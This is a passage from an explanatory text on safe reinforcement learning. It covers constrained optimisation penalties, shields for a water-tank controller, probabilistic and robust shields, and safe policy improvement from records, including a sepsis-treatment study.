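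The two-state problem shows why. There the return is 1 − 0.75p, the cost is 0.5 − 0.75p, the limit is 0, and the best policy stays left with probability p = 2/3. Suppose φ equals the excess itself. Below p = 2/3, raising p by 0.01 lowers the return by 0.0075 and the penalty by 0.0075ρ, so the agent gains whenever ρ is above 1. Above p = 2/3, the penalty is zero and the return keeps falling. Any ρ above 1, the value of the Lagrange multiplier, therefore gives exactly the best policy.

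If φ is instead half the square of the excess, the penalty for a small excess is almost zero, so the best policy always exceeds the limit a little. That policy's cost is 0.1 when ρ is 10 and 0.01 when ρ is 100.

The penalty depends on the average cost of the whole policy, so a designer cannot write it as a fixed reward for a single step. The training program has to measure the cost and compare it with the limit, as a Lagrangian method does.

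The sharp corner also makes training harder. If ρ is 20, the weight on cost is 20 when the measured cost is just above 25 and 0 when it is just below. The measured cost varies from batch to batch, so when it is near 25 the weight can jump between these values. Belouadah and colleagues warn that the large penalties these methods often need can amplify errors and make the agent too cautious. The designer also has to choose a ρ larger than the multiplier without knowing the multiplier's value.

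Their own algorithm, CSPO, keeps an ordinary multiplier and adds a correction while the policy is over the limit. The weight on cost becomes

λ + α(C − d)/‖∇C‖²

where ‖∇C‖ measures how steeply the cost responds to changes in the policy's parameters. If the cost is 10 over the limit and the steepness is 5, the shortest way back is a step of length 2. If the steepness is 20, a step of 0.5 is enough and a longer one would overshoot. The number α, between 0 and 1, is the share of the excess that each correction aims to remove. The correction disappears within the limit, so it does not change which policies solve the original problem.

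### Results in 2026

Belouadah and colleagues compared CSPO with 11 other algorithms on nine tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a 2023 benchmark that again uses the Point and Car robots. They ran each algorithm five times for 10 million steps per run, with a cost limit of 25. The table lists return and then cost for the four navigation tasks, averaged over the last fifth of training, excluding the extremes. IPO uses a penalty that rises steeply as the cost approaches the limit from below, and EPO trains a separate network to set a penalty for exceeding the limit.

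| Task | CSPO | PPO-Lagrangian | CPO | IPO | EPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 23.8, 23.7 | 21.8, 22.0 | 22.6, 26.9 | 23.4, 27.5 | 20.2, 24.6 |
| CarGoal | 27.1, 24.0 | 27.7, 26.8 | 26.7, 27.4 | 27.4, 27.1 | 25.1, 25.2 |
| PointButton | 10.2, 24.4 | 9.1, 24.1 | 7.0, 25.0 | 7.9, 28.6 | 6.4, 24.3 |
| CarButton | 0.7, 23.4 | 0.5, 25.8 | 0.9, 33.3 | 1.1, 34.7 | 0.1, 24.2 |

CSPO stayed within the limit on all four tasks and had the highest return of any method that did. IPO exceeded the limit on all four, while EPO stayed close to it but had lower returns. C-TRPO, a 2025 method related to CPO and designed to restrict each update to safe policies, exceeded the limit on three tasks.

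CSPO's lead over PPO-Lagrangian, the 2019 method, is modest. On PointGoal their returns were 23.8 ± 0.75 and 21.8 ± 2.4, so the ranges overlap. On CarGoal PPO-Lagrangian had a slightly higher return, and it ranks lower only because its cost was 1.8 over the limit. CSPO was also not always the best on the five running and swimming tasks. On the HalfCheetah robot, Zhang and colleagues' algorithm had a return of 2,871 within the limit, compared with 2,008 for CSPO.

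A trained policy can also become outdated when the hazards change. An agent trained on a weighted sum of reward and cost then has to relearn its value estimates. The agent in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler, 2026) instead learns which situations each action tends to lead to, and multiplies these predictions by separate estimates of reward and cost. After the hazards changed in a simple two-dimensional maze, this agent needed only a few interactions to adapt.

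### Harm during training

An agent can finish with a cost near 25 after breaking the limit many times during training, so Belouadah and colleagues also measured how long each algorithm took to get back within the limit after exceeding it. On PointGoal, CSPO took an average of 3.1 rounds of 20,000 steps and had 66 violations, while PPO-Lagrangian took 7.1 rounds and had 112 violations. On PointButton, CSPO again recovered faster than PPO-Lagrangian but had more violations, 104 compared with 83. With three of the running robots, an augmented Lagrangian method called APPO recovered faster than CSPO.

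These measures count only the time spent over the limit. Ray and colleagues prefer to count every unsafe step, since a collision does the same damage whether or not the robot is over the limit. By their measure, a Point robot that averages exactly 25 unsafe steps per episode throughout training accumulates 250,000 over 10 million steps. Ray and colleagues think algorithms that neither store past experience nor learn a model of the environment are unlikely to reduce this total much, because such agents have to keep running into hazards to learn about them.

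## A water tank controller with a shield that blocks unsafe actions

If the designer already knows how harm happens, a shield can block dangerous actions from the first step of training. Alshiekh and colleagues explain how to build one for a hot-water tank.

A controller opens or closes the tank's inlet valve once a second. The heater's energy use depends on the water level, but nobody knows exactly how, so the agent has to learn which levels are cheapest. The designer does know the following about the water:

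- The tank holds 100 litres.
- Between 1 and 2 litres flow in per second when the valve is open, and none when it is closed.
- Between 0 and 1 litre flows out per second.

### From a written rule to a list of allowed actions

The tank must never run dry or overflow. To limit wear, the valve must also stay in each new position for at least three seconds. Alshiekh and colleagues write this rule in linear temporal logic, which extends ordinary logic with operators for time. G means "at every step" and X means "at the next step", so XX refers to two steps ahead. All four of these conditions must hold:

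- G(level > 0)
- G(level < 100)
- G((open ∧ X close) → XX close ∧ XXX close)
- G((close ∧ X open) → XX open ∧ XXX open)

Under the third condition, if the valve is open now and closed at the next step, it must stay closed for the two steps after that.

A program combines the rule and the facts about the water into a game. Each state of the game records the water level and how long the valve has been in its current position. Every second, the controller picks a valve setting and an opponent picks any flows that the model permits. The controller loses if the tank ever breaks the rule. The game has 602 states, counting all violations as one state and all departures from the model as another.

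The program solves the game backwards, using a procedure described in the survey *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025). It starts with the set of violating states and adds every state from which the opponent can force a violation, repeating this until it finds no more. The shield then allows an action only if every possible result is a state outside this set.

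Suppose the tank holds 3 litres and the valve has been open for some time. Closing it is safe for the next second, because at most 1 litre can leave in that time, but the valve then has to stay closed for two more seconds.

| Seconds after closing | Lowest possible level | Can the controller reopen the valve? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 litres | no |
| 2 | 1 litre | no |
| 3 | 0 litres | too late |

Working backwards, the program finds that 1 litre with one second of closure left is a losing state, and so is 2 litres with two seconds left. Closing the valve at 3 litres can lead to these states, so the shield blocks it. Closing it at 4 litres leaves at least 1 litre after three seconds. The controller can then open the valve, and the inflow at least matches the outflow. Near the top of the tank, opening the valve at 93 litres can raise the level to 99 in three seconds, which is within the rule,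 but opening it at 94 could raise the level to 100.

Alshiekh and colleagues give the limits of 4 and 93 litres. With levels in whole litres, the same arithmetic gives the other two limits in this table.

| Valve | The agent may leave it alone | The agent may change it |
|---|---|---|
| Closed for at least 3 seconds | at 2 litres or more | at 93 litres or less |
| Open for at least 3 seconds | at 97 litres or less | at 4 litres or more |
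| Changed less than 3 seconds ago | always | never |

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield blocks no more than it has to, given the model. For every blocked action, some tank that fits the model could break the rule afterwards. The real tank may be safer. If its outflow never exceeded 0.5 litres per second, closing the valve at 3 litres would be safe, but the shield would still block it.

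### Offering safe actions or correcting unsafe ones

A preemptive shield, or pre-shield, gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. At 3 litres with the valve open, the list contains only "open". A post-posed shield, or post-shield, lets the agent choose any action and replaces unsafe choices. A post-shield works with any learning algorithm and even with a policy that is already trained, whereas a pre-shield needs an algorithm that can limit its choices to the safe list. The agent can also rank several actions for a post-shield, which carries out the first safe one.

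Replacing an action raises the question of how to reward the agent. Suppose the agent proposes closing the valve at 3 litres, the shield keeps it open, and the heater's energy use gives a reward of −2. Alshiekh and colleagues consider two ways to score the proposal:

- The agent receives the same −2 for "close". It then values closing and staying open equally, and never learns to avoid closing.
- The agent receives a punishment for "close", such as −10. It can then learn that closing is a bad idea without ever draining the tank.

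If the designer removes the shield, an agent trained in the first way may close the valve and let the tank run dry. The punishment makes this less likely, but Alshiekh and colleagues warn that the final policy may still include unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on in both cases. A pre-shield has a similar problem. The agent never tries the blocked actions, so its estimates of them keep their starting values. If those values are 0 and all real rewards are negative, the agent will prefer the blocked actions once the shield is gone.

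Könighofer and colleagues recommend crediting the reward to the action the shield carried out. The agent must also take the replacement into account when it learns. In the earlier example of a pedestrian in front of the delivery robot, the shield raised the probability of waiting from 0.3 to 0.75. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) points out that an agent unaware of this change updates its policy as if it had chosen all those safe actions itself, and loses the usual guarantee that learning converges. Alshiekh and colleagues show that the guarantee still holds if the shield's behaviour is fixed and the agent can observe the shield's state. In the tank, observing this state means knowing how long ago the valve last moved.

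### Experiments with absolute shields

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on five tasks.

| Task | Rule | Time to compute the shield | Result with the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9×9 grid | No crashes, and no more than two steps in a row on a bomb | 2 s | Full reward, which an unshielded agent with a large penalty did not reach |
| 15×9 grid with a moving opponent | No crashes | 0.6 s | Best path found only with a ranking of three actions and no punishment |
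| Car driving round a block | No crashes into walls | 2 s | No crashes, while the unshielded car still crashed at the end of training |
| *Seaquest*, a submarine game | Surface before oxygen runs out, but not early without divers | not reported | No violations and about the same score |
| Water tank | The rule above | under 1 s | Best policy learned sooner |

Punishing an agent for actions that the shield replaces may prepare it to work without the shield, but in the 15×9 grid the punished agents settled on a longer path.

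These experiments tested how well agents learn under a correct shield. They did not test what happens when the model is wrong. In the two grids the model was exact, and in *Seaquest* the shield read the depth and oxygen directly from the simulator.

In a newer test, Könighofer and colleagues trained a simulated drone to deliver packages while a second drone moved around the same grid. Their shield assumed that the second drone would always try to collide. The shielded agent never collided and learned much faster than the unshielded agent, which eventually earned a similar reward but only after many collisions. Könighofer and colleagues add that a shield can slow learning, because an agent may learn something useful from unsafe states.

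### Safety filters for continuous actions

Control engineers use similar components, called safety filters, for machines whose actions vary continuously. One common type uses a control barrier function, h, which is zero or more as long as the machine is safe. The filter requires

h(next state) ≥ (1 − α) · h(current state)

where α is between 0 and 1. For a tank with an adjustable valve, h could be 99 minus the level. With α = 0.25, the level may rise by at most 2 litres in the next second when the tank holds 91 litres, and by at most 0.5 litres when it holds 97. If the agent asks for more water, the filter picks the closest inflow that meets the condition. The designer has to find a function h that always leaves at least one permitted action.

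*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) mentions two projects that applied barrier functions to learning agents. Könighofer and colleagues also list Simplex designs, which hand control to a simpler, trusted controller when the learned one may become unsafe.

### Shields that allow some risk

A shield that forbids all risk may leave the agent with little to do. It would keep the delivery robot out of the market street altogether. A probabilistic shield instead blocks an action only if its risk is too high. The risk is

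risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · m(s′)

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′, and m(s′) is the lowest probability of later harm that any policy can achieve from s′. The calculation therefore assumes that the agent will behave as safely as possible after this one action.

Könighofer and colleagues allow an action if its risk is at most a threshold ε. Jansen and colleagues instead compare each action with the safest one available, and allow it if

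δ · risk(s, a) ≤ risk of the safest action

With δ = 0.5, the shield allows any action that is at most twice as risky as the safest one. The limit is therefore 2 per cent when the safest action has a 1 per cent risk, and 80 per cent when it has a 40 per cent risk. The safest action always passes this test, but every action might fail a fixed threshold. If that happens, the software in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* allows only the least risky actions.

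Jansen and colleagues tested their shield on Pac-Man, where the player collects dots in a maze while ghosts chase them. They first learned a model of how the ghosts move, then calculated the risk of being caught within the next 10 steps. In one maze, leaving the dots out of the model cut it from about 10⁵⁰ states to 10¹². The table gives averages over 300 training games.

| Maze and ghosts | Games won without shield | Games won with shield | Score without shield | Score with shield |
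|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9×7, one ghost | 4% | 84% | −360 | 535 |
| 17×6, two ghosts | 4% | 40% | −196 | 254 |
| 17×10, three ghosts | 1% | 7% | −221 | −41 |
| 27×25, four ghosts | 0% | 0% | −129 | 340 |

With three or four ghosts, looking 10 steps ahead was not enough to keep them from surrounding the player. A longer horizon takes more computation, and errors in the learned model accumulate over more steps.

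In another drone test by Könighofer and colleagues, wind pushed the drone off course with a probability of 5 per cent. They compared thresholds of 0, 0.03 and 0.05 over a horizon of 20 steps. Lower thresholds led to fewer crashes, but at 0 the drone flew all the way round a building. At 0.03 and 0.05, it learned faster and earned more reward than at 0 or with no shield.

### Risk over a whole episode

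A threshold on each action does not limit the total risk of an episode. Könighofer and colleagues illustrate this with a four-step task in which action A is safe and action B causes harm with probability 0.1. The designer wants a total risk of at most 0.1, so the agent may choose B once. At every step, the shield calculates that choosing B now and A from then on has a risk of 0.1, and allows B. An agent that chooses B every time has a total risk of 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34 per cent. Similarly, a single trip through the market street has a risk of 0.1 per cent, so a threshold of 0.1 per cent would let the delivery robot take that street on all 20 trips, with about a 2 per cent chance of injuring someone during the shift.

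Better bookkeeping solves only part of this problem. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that no shield of the usual kind can both enforce a limit on total risk and leave every safe policy unchanged. In the paper's example, the agent enters one of two branches with equal probability, and each branch offers an action that always causes harm. The limit on the probability of harm is 50 per cent. A policy that takes the harmful action on only one branch meets the limit, but a policy that takes it on both is certain to cause harm. The shield has information only about the branch the agent is on, so it cannot distinguish between these policies.

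Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, get round this by making the agent commit itself in advance. The agent carries a risk budget *q*, which starts at the limit for the whole run. With each action, it assigns a new budget q′(s′) to every state that might come next, subject to

Σ P(s′ | s, a) · q′(s′) ≤ q

A state's budget cannot be less than the lowest risk achievable from that state, so an unsafe state always has a budget of 1. In the four-step task, choosing B with a budget of 0.1 requires 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × q′ ≤ 0.1. So q′ must be 0, and the agent must choose A from then on. If the limit were 0.19, the agent would have a budget of 0.1 left and could choose B once more. In the two-branch example, the agent can give one branch a budget of 1 and the other a budget of 0. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the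 total risk stays within the limit and that, with exact risk estimates, the best safe policy remains available.

The shield was compared with PPO-Lagrangian and CPO on several small tasks, including a bridge over lava and a version of Pac-Man with more than 100,000 states. The limits on total risk ranged from 0.1 to 5 per cent. The shielded agent stayed within them throughout training and earned more reward than the two constrained methods, which learned to stay within the limits but did not earn high rewards on every task. However, the shield started with the exact probabilities of the safety-relevant events, which the other two methods had to learn by trial and error.

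Heck and colleagues take another approach, in which the shield allows more actions as it analyses more records of past situations and choices. The guarantee holds at every stage, but the shield may need a very large set of records before it allows many actions.

### When the model comes from data

Few designers know the exact probabilities, and estimating them from a small sample can be dangerous. An action with a 5 per cent risk of causing an accident has a 60 per cent chance of causing none in ten tries. If none occurred, a shield that relied on the observed frequency would treat the action as harmless.

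*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) replaces each estimated probability with a range of plausible values and assumes the worst one. After ten tries without an accident, a standard 95 per cent interval for the risk still extends up to 31 per cent. Bringing the upper limit below 1 per cent takes 368 accident-free tries. A real shield needs even more, because the ranges for all actions in all states must be correct at the same time.

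Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the shields with 10 to 20,000 samples per action in each state. Shields based on observed frequencies often missed the required safety level when the number of samples was small or moderate. The cautious shields met it, but the agent earned less reward until more data was available. In a slippery version of Pac-Man, however, small samples left so much uncertainty that no cautious shield could meet the requirement. The mathematical proof is stronger evidence than these tests, because each measurement of safety used only 15 episodes, too few to confirm a risk of a few per cent.

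The samples came from a simulator. On a real machine, someone would have to try the dangerous actions to measure them, and the harm would occur before training instead of during it. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) updates the shield with data that the agent gathers as it learns. The agent has to explore beyond the actions that the current shield allows, which trades some safety for information.

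### When the guarantee fails

If the model is right, a shield like the tank's prevents every violation during training as well as afterwards, which most penalty and cost-limit methods do not promise. Small errors can break the shield's guarantee, however:

- If the inflow can reach 3 litres per second, opening the valve at 93 litres can raise the level to 102.
- If the sensor reads 2 litres too low, the shield will allow the valve to open at 95 litres, and the level can reach 101.
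- The rule says nothing about temperature, so the shield does nothing to prevent the water from becoming too cold.

Alshiekh and colleagues solve a game in which the controller wins if a flow falls outside the model, so their proof no longer holds once the real tank departs from the model. Könighofer and colleagues similarly warn that a shield can keep a drone away from a state labelled "collision" but cannot ensure that the camera recognises the obstacle.

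A shield also works only if a safe action exists. If the outflow could reach 1.5 litres per second, the tank might lose half a litre per second even with the valve open. No shield could then enforce the rule indefinitely, whatever the starting level. Könighofer and colleagues say the practical solution is to relax the safety requirement. Training with a penalty instead would still produce a policy, though the tank might sometimes run dry.

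The three approaches require different knowledge from the tank's designer.

| | Penalty | Cost limit | Shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| The designer chooses | how much energy one overflow is worth | how many overflows to accept on average | which levels and valve changes to forbid |
| The designer must know | how large a penalty will deter overflows | that some policy can meet the limit | the highest and lowest possible flows |
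| The system must measure | each overflow | each overflow | the level, accurately, every second |

The shield's designer can ignore the heater. The absolute version of the shield needs only the range of possible flows, not their probabilities, and an engineer can find that range in the specifications of the pump and pipes. The movements of pedestrians in a market street are much harder to bound, and a bound loose enough to cover a running child may leave the delivery robot with no safe action except to stand still.

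Building the model also takes specialist skills. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* cites this as one reason few researchers use shields. Another is the lack of software that works with standard training programs. The paper's software writes the model automatically for a family of grid worlds. For other tasks the designer has to write the model, and the software has to list every state individually, which restricts it to small problems.

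## Sepsis treatment and the promise that total reward will not fall

The water tank's shield relies on known limits for the flows in and out. Nobody has such limits for patients in intensive care, and a learning program cannot try out doses on them. The no-worsening constraint instead uses doctors' current practice and hospital records of how their patients fared. It takes that practice as the baseline π₀ and requires a probability of at least 1 − δ that a new policy π has an expected return no more than ζ below the baseline's. One way to get this assurance from records is to test a finished policy against old episodes, and another is to restrict which policies the program may consider.

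### Testing a new policy on old episodes

Old episodes show what happens under the baseline, not under the new policy. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, correct for this by multiplying the return of each episode by a weight. (This is a different Thomas from the one whose penalty bound allows for discounting.) The weight is

w = π(a₁ | s₁)/π₀(a₁ | s₁) × π(a₂ | s₂)/π₀(a₂ | s₂) × …

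with one factor for each decision in the episode. Suppose that doctors give a drug at each decision with probability 0.2, and the new policy would give it with probability 0.6. With two decisions per patient, a patient who received the drug both times has a weight of 3 × 3 = 9, and one who never received it has a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The weighted returns average out to the new policy's expected return. With ten decisions, however, a patient who received the drug every time has a weight of 59,049, and only about one patient in 10 million does. Most sets of records contain no such patient, and in a set that does, that one patient swamps all the others.

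An estimate this erratic needs a safety margin. In *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015), the same researchers proposed a lower confidence bound, a figure that the true expected return exceeds with probability 1 − δ. A simple version comes from Student's t-test:

bound = mean − t × (standard deviation)/√n

Suppose 400 weighted returns have a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.8. For δ = 0.05, *t* is 1.65 and the lower bound is 0.43. The new policy passes if the baseline scores 0.40 but fails if the baseline scores 0.45, even though the estimate of 0.50 is above both scores.

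The t-test assumes that sample means follow a bell curve, which is doubtful when a few weights are huge. Thomas and colleagues also tried a strict bound that doesn't need this assumption. On simulated data with a similar shape, the strict bound was never wrong in 100,000 trials, although a 5 per cent error rate was allowed, so it was far more conservative than necessary. A third method, which resamples the data, was wrong about 5 per cent of the time.

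Testing many policies on the same records would undermine any of these bounds. If a program tests two bad policies, each with a 5 per cent chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes can reach 10 per cent. Thomas and colleagues therefore use a fifth of the episodes to choose one promising candidate and test only that candidate on the rest. If it fails, the program returns "No Solution Found" and the baseline stays in use.

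They tested this on a small grid, on Mountain Car (a standard problem in which a weak car must climb a hill) and on a model of targeted advertising built from a large company's data. With the strict bound, the program needed 900 episodes of Mountain Car to find an improvement it could guarantee, or 400 with an extra step against overfitting. With δ at 5 per cent, it wrongly approved a policy in fewer than 0.6 per cent of cases on Mountain Car and never in the other two problems.

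The guarantee assumes that the future resembles the past and that the records include whatever the doctors based their decisions on. If doctors gave the drug mainly to patients who looked worse than their charts suggest, the records will make the drug seem more dangerous than it is.

### Copying the baseline where records are thin

Laroche and colleagues call their method SPIBB, for safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping. It uses the records to estimate a model of the environment and to count how often each action was taken in each state. If an action has too few records in a state, the new policy copies the baseline's probability of choosing it in that state. All the remaining probability goes to the well-recorded action that looks best under the estimated model.

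For example, suppose the records contain 50 patients in the same state and the program requires at least 7 records of an action.

| Treatment | Baseline probability | Patients | Survived | Ordinary learning | SPIBB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No drug | 0.7 | 35 | 28 | 0 | 0 |
| Low dose | 0.2 | 10 | 9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| High dose | 0.1 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 0.1 |

An ordinary program chooses the high dose for everyone because all five patients who received it survived. SPIBB gives the high dose only as often as the doctors did. Laroche and colleagues also tried a variant that may choose an action with few records less often than the baseline, but never more often. They could not prove that this variant is safe, but it was even safer in their experiments than the version with the proof.

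The proof itself says little at realistic sample sizes. With S states, A actions, a largest possible return of V and a threshold of N records, the tolerated loss is

ζ = 4V/(1 − γ) × √( (2/N) ln(2SA2ˢ/δ) ) − (estimated gain over the baseline)

With 750 states, 25 actions, returns between −100 and 100, γ = 0.99, δ = 0.05 and a threshold of 10 records, the first term is about 413,000. The return can never fall by more than 200, so the guarantee rules nothing out. Reducing the first term to 10 would take about 17 billion records of every action in every state. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) lowers the data requirement by using known structure in the environment. For instance, if one unknown probability governs many transitions, records of all of them can help estimate it.

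Some variants have no valid proof at all. Soft-SPIBB, from 2019, gives the program a budget for changing the policy in each state:

Σₐ e(s, a) |π(a | s) − π₀(a | s)| ≤ ε

Here *e* measures uncertainty and is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of records, so the same change in an action's probability uses half the budget when the action has four times the records. The method's inventors claimed a safety guarantee, and later papers repeated the claim. Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022) showed in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches on Discrete Markov Decision Processes* that the guarantee does not hold.

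The original proof assumes that uncertainty grows by a factor of less than 1/γ from one step to the next, where γ is the discount factor. Suppose one state leads to either of two others with equal probability. After 100 visits to the first state, each of the others has had about 50, so the uncertainty there is about 1.41 (√2) times as large as in the first state. With γ = 0.99, the proof requires a factor below about 1.01. Scholl and colleagues also checked the assumption on the random grids from the original experiments and found no case where it held throughout with a discount factor above 0.6.

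Their corrected algorithm also requires the new policy's choices in each state to be at least as good as the baseline's, judged by the average returns in the records. In their experiments, however, they set δ to 1 for every Soft-SPIBB variant, including the corrected one. This makes the constraint's confidence level, 1 − δ, zero, so the experiments show how the algorithms perform but do not test a guarantee at any useful confidence level.

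### Extra parcels can pay for extra injuries

Even a perfect guarantee of this kind covers only the total reward. Suppose a delivery robot receives +1 per parcel and −10 per injury, and the company can choose between two replacements.

| Robot | Parcels per month | Injuries per month | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 100 | 2 | 80 |
| Faster | 140 | 5 | 90 |
| Safer | 75 | 0 | 75 |

With ζ = 0, the constraint accepts the faster robot, which injures two and a half times as many people, and rejects the safer one, which injures nobody. These figures are exact, so more data would not change the result.

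The general bound follows from writing the return as J = G − λH, where G is the return from goals, H is the expected amount of harm and λ is the penalty per unit of harm. Requiring J(π) ≥ J(π₀) − ζ gives

H(π) − H(π₀) ≤ ( G(π) − G(π₀) + ζ ) / λ

Apart from the tolerance ζ, harm may rise by up to the gain in goal return divided by the penalty. For the faster robot, this permits a rise of 40/10 = 4 injuries a month, to a total of 6. A penalty of 100 would reduce the permitted rise to 0.4 injuries, but no finite penalty reduces it to zero while parcels keep increasing. As in the published driving rewards, the penalty is an exchange rate between goal return and harm.

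### No worsening on each signal

Satija, Pineau and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Objective SPIBB*, make the same point about summed rewards and propose keeping the signals apart. A new policy must satisfy

P( J_k(π) > J_k(π₀) − ζ for every signal k ) > 1 − δ

where each J_k is the expected return from one signal, such as parcels or the negative of injuries. The user also gives weights, which determine what the program maximises among the policies that pass. The faster robot now fails, whatever the weights. The rule works like a constrained MDP in which the baseline's own level of harm sets the cost limit, so the designer does not have to choose a number.

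Satija and colleagues built two versions. The first uses the reweighting method, with a separate lower bound for each signal. For *d* signals, each bound may be wrong with probability δ/*d*, which keeps the total chance of error within δ. The second extends Soft-SPIBB. In every state, the new policy must stay within the budget for change, and its choices must be no worse than the baseline's on any signal, according to the estimated model. Because this condition applies in each state separately, a safer choice in one state cannot make up for a riskier choice in another.

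The condition resembles the correction by Scholl and colleagues, but its values come from the estimated model. The corrected proof requires averages of recorded returns, so it does not carry over directly.

A rule against any worsening also rejects the safer robot, because that robot delivers fewer parcels. In *SNPL*, Cho, Pop and colleagues (2025) let the designer set a different tolerance for each outcome. They used records from an experiment at a consumer technology company to decide which users should receive text messages. They required the new policy not to lower the share of users who stayed, but allowed it to raise messaging costs by up to 50 per cent.

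There were 2,949 candidate policies and about 13,000 records, and many of the differences were much smaller than the noise. Cho and colleagues add randomness to the selection so that no single record can influence it much. The program can then use all the records both to choose a policy and to test it. With this method, it found an acceptable policy up to 300 per cent more often than by splitting the records or widening the bounds to cover every candidate. Their guarantee covers single decisions, where one choice does not affect the next situation.

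Satija and colleagues tested their versions on 100 random 10×10 grids. An agent had to cross from one corner to the opposite corner, and each of the remaining cells had a 30 per cent chance of being a pit. One signal gave +1,000 for reaching the goal and −1 for each step before that. The second gave −1 for each action taken in a pit. The baseline policies mixed the best policy with random moves in four different proportions, and the records contained between 10 and 2,000 episodes. A new policy counted as a failure if it did worse than the baseline on either signal.

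A program that maximised the weighted total failed often, no matter how much data it had. A second program, which checked each signal against the estimated model but ignored the model's uncertainty, failed often when records were few and less often as they increased. Both versions by Satija and colleagues kept the failure rate below the chosen 10 per cent, although a larger budget for change raised the failure rate of the Soft-SPIBB version. Both still found improvements with up to 17 signals, but with more than that they mostly returned the baseline.

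None of the programs applied a no-worsening constraint to total reward, so the grids do not show how often that constraint lets gains make up for losses. In the runs where Soft-SPIBB did best, Satija and colleagues had also tuned its budget on a grid where they could measure the true returns, which a hospital cannot do.

### Survival and rare treatments

Sepsis is an extreme response to infection that damages the organs. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but the right doses for a given patient remain uncertain. Satija and colleagues used the records of 20,954 intensive-care patients from a public database. They divided each stay into four-hour steps and grouped the patients' measurements into 750 states. Each action combines one of five levels of fluids with one of five levels of vasopressors, which gives 25 actions.

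The first signal gives +100 if the patient survives and −100 if not. The second gives −10 for each rare treatment, meaning one that appears fewer than 10 times in the training records for that state. This second signal addresses a problem other researchers had found in an earlier sepsis program, which recommended implausibly aggressive treatment.

The table gives estimates averaged over ten random splits of the records. "Single score" is the program that maximises the weighted total, and "SPIBB" is the Soft-SPIBB version. The penalty column shows the second signal with its sign reversed, so lower is better.

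| Weights (survival, rare treatments) | Policy | Survival return | Rare-treatment penalty | No worse on both? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | Doctors | 64.78 | 13.58 | – |
| 1, 0 | Single score | 97.68 | 27.64 | no |
| 1, 0 | SPIBB | 66.11 | 13.42 | yes |
| 1, 1 | Single score | 87.17 | 2.41 | yes |
| 1, 1 | SPIBB | 86.77 | 2.53 | yes |
| 0, 1 | Single score | 58.27 | 0.04 | no |
| 0, 1 | SPIBB | 76.07 | 0.07 | yes |
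| 0, 0 | Single score | −89.39 | 22.99 | no |
| 0, 0 | SPIBB | 67.73 | 13.24 | yes |

The doctors' penalty of 13.58 corresponds to about 1.4 rare treatments per patient. The policy that maximised survival alone doubled the penalty to 27.64. If the no-worsening constraint applied to the sum of the two signals, this policy would still pass, with a total of 97.68 − 27.64 = 70.04 against the doctors' 51.20. The estimated gain in survival would outweigh the penalty for the extra rare treatments.

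With equal weights, the single-score program also passed and did slightly better than SPIBB on both signals. Satija and colleagues call this a rare case in which the weights happen to suit every method, and say such weights are generally hard to find. In the last two rows, both weights are zero, so the single-score program has nothing to optimize and its policy is disastrous, while SPIBB's policy stays close to the doctors'.

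The policies also differ in how often they recommend vasopressors. In 722 of the 750 states, the doctors' most common choice was to give none. The policy that maximised survival alone recommended them in 562 of those states, with a large dose in 295. The SPIBB policy with equal weights recommended them in 93, with a large dose in 47.

Much of this difference probably comes from the weights, because the first policy gave no weight to rare treatments and the second did. A fairer comparison would use the single-score policy with equal weights, which had an even lower rare-treatment penalty than SPIBB, but Satija and colleagues do not give that policy's vasopressor count.

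Rarity is also only a proxy for harm, since a rare treatment may be right for an unusual patient and a common one may be harmful. In another test, Satija and colleagues deleted rare treatments, defined as those with fewer than 100 instances, from the training records. The single-score program's survival return fell to 11.26, far below the doctors' 65.95. When they kept the records and used the separate signal instead, their method reached 86.75, so some uncommon treatments were evidently important.

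The survival figures are estimates from old records, since nobody treated a patient with these policies, and some are implausibly high. About 86 per cent of the patients survived. Without discounting, the doctors' survival return would be about 72, so discounting over the length of a stay reduces it to roughly 89 per cent of that. If every patient survived and stays did not get shorter, the return would be about 89, which is below the estimate of 97.68. Even SPIBB's 86.77 would mean cutting deaths from 14 per cent to about 1.5 per cent. Satija and colleagues warn that their results do not make the policies ready for use.

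The sepsis experiment does not test a confidence level either, because Satija and colleagues fixed δ at 1 for SPIBB and adjusted only the budget for change, as Scholl and colleagues did. Because the doctors set the standard, any harm in their current practice can continue. The insulin and HIV studies address this problem by measuring harm separately.

### Twenty updates in a row

A hospital or company that adopts one new policy will probably want another when more records come in. Frequent updates can help because each better policy produces records that are more useful for finding the next. With 200 episodes of Mountain Car, Thomas and colleagues reached a normalised return of about 0.6 by updating once and 0.7 to 0.86 by updating repeatedly.

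However, each update carries its own risk of error. If each of 20 independent updates has a 5 per cent chance of making the policy worse than allowed, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

In the worst case, every proposed update is bad and passes with the full probability the confidence level allows, which is 5 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. According to *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026), the chance of accepting at least one bad update then exceeds one half after 14 updates at 95 per cent confidence, and after 139 at 99.5 per cent.

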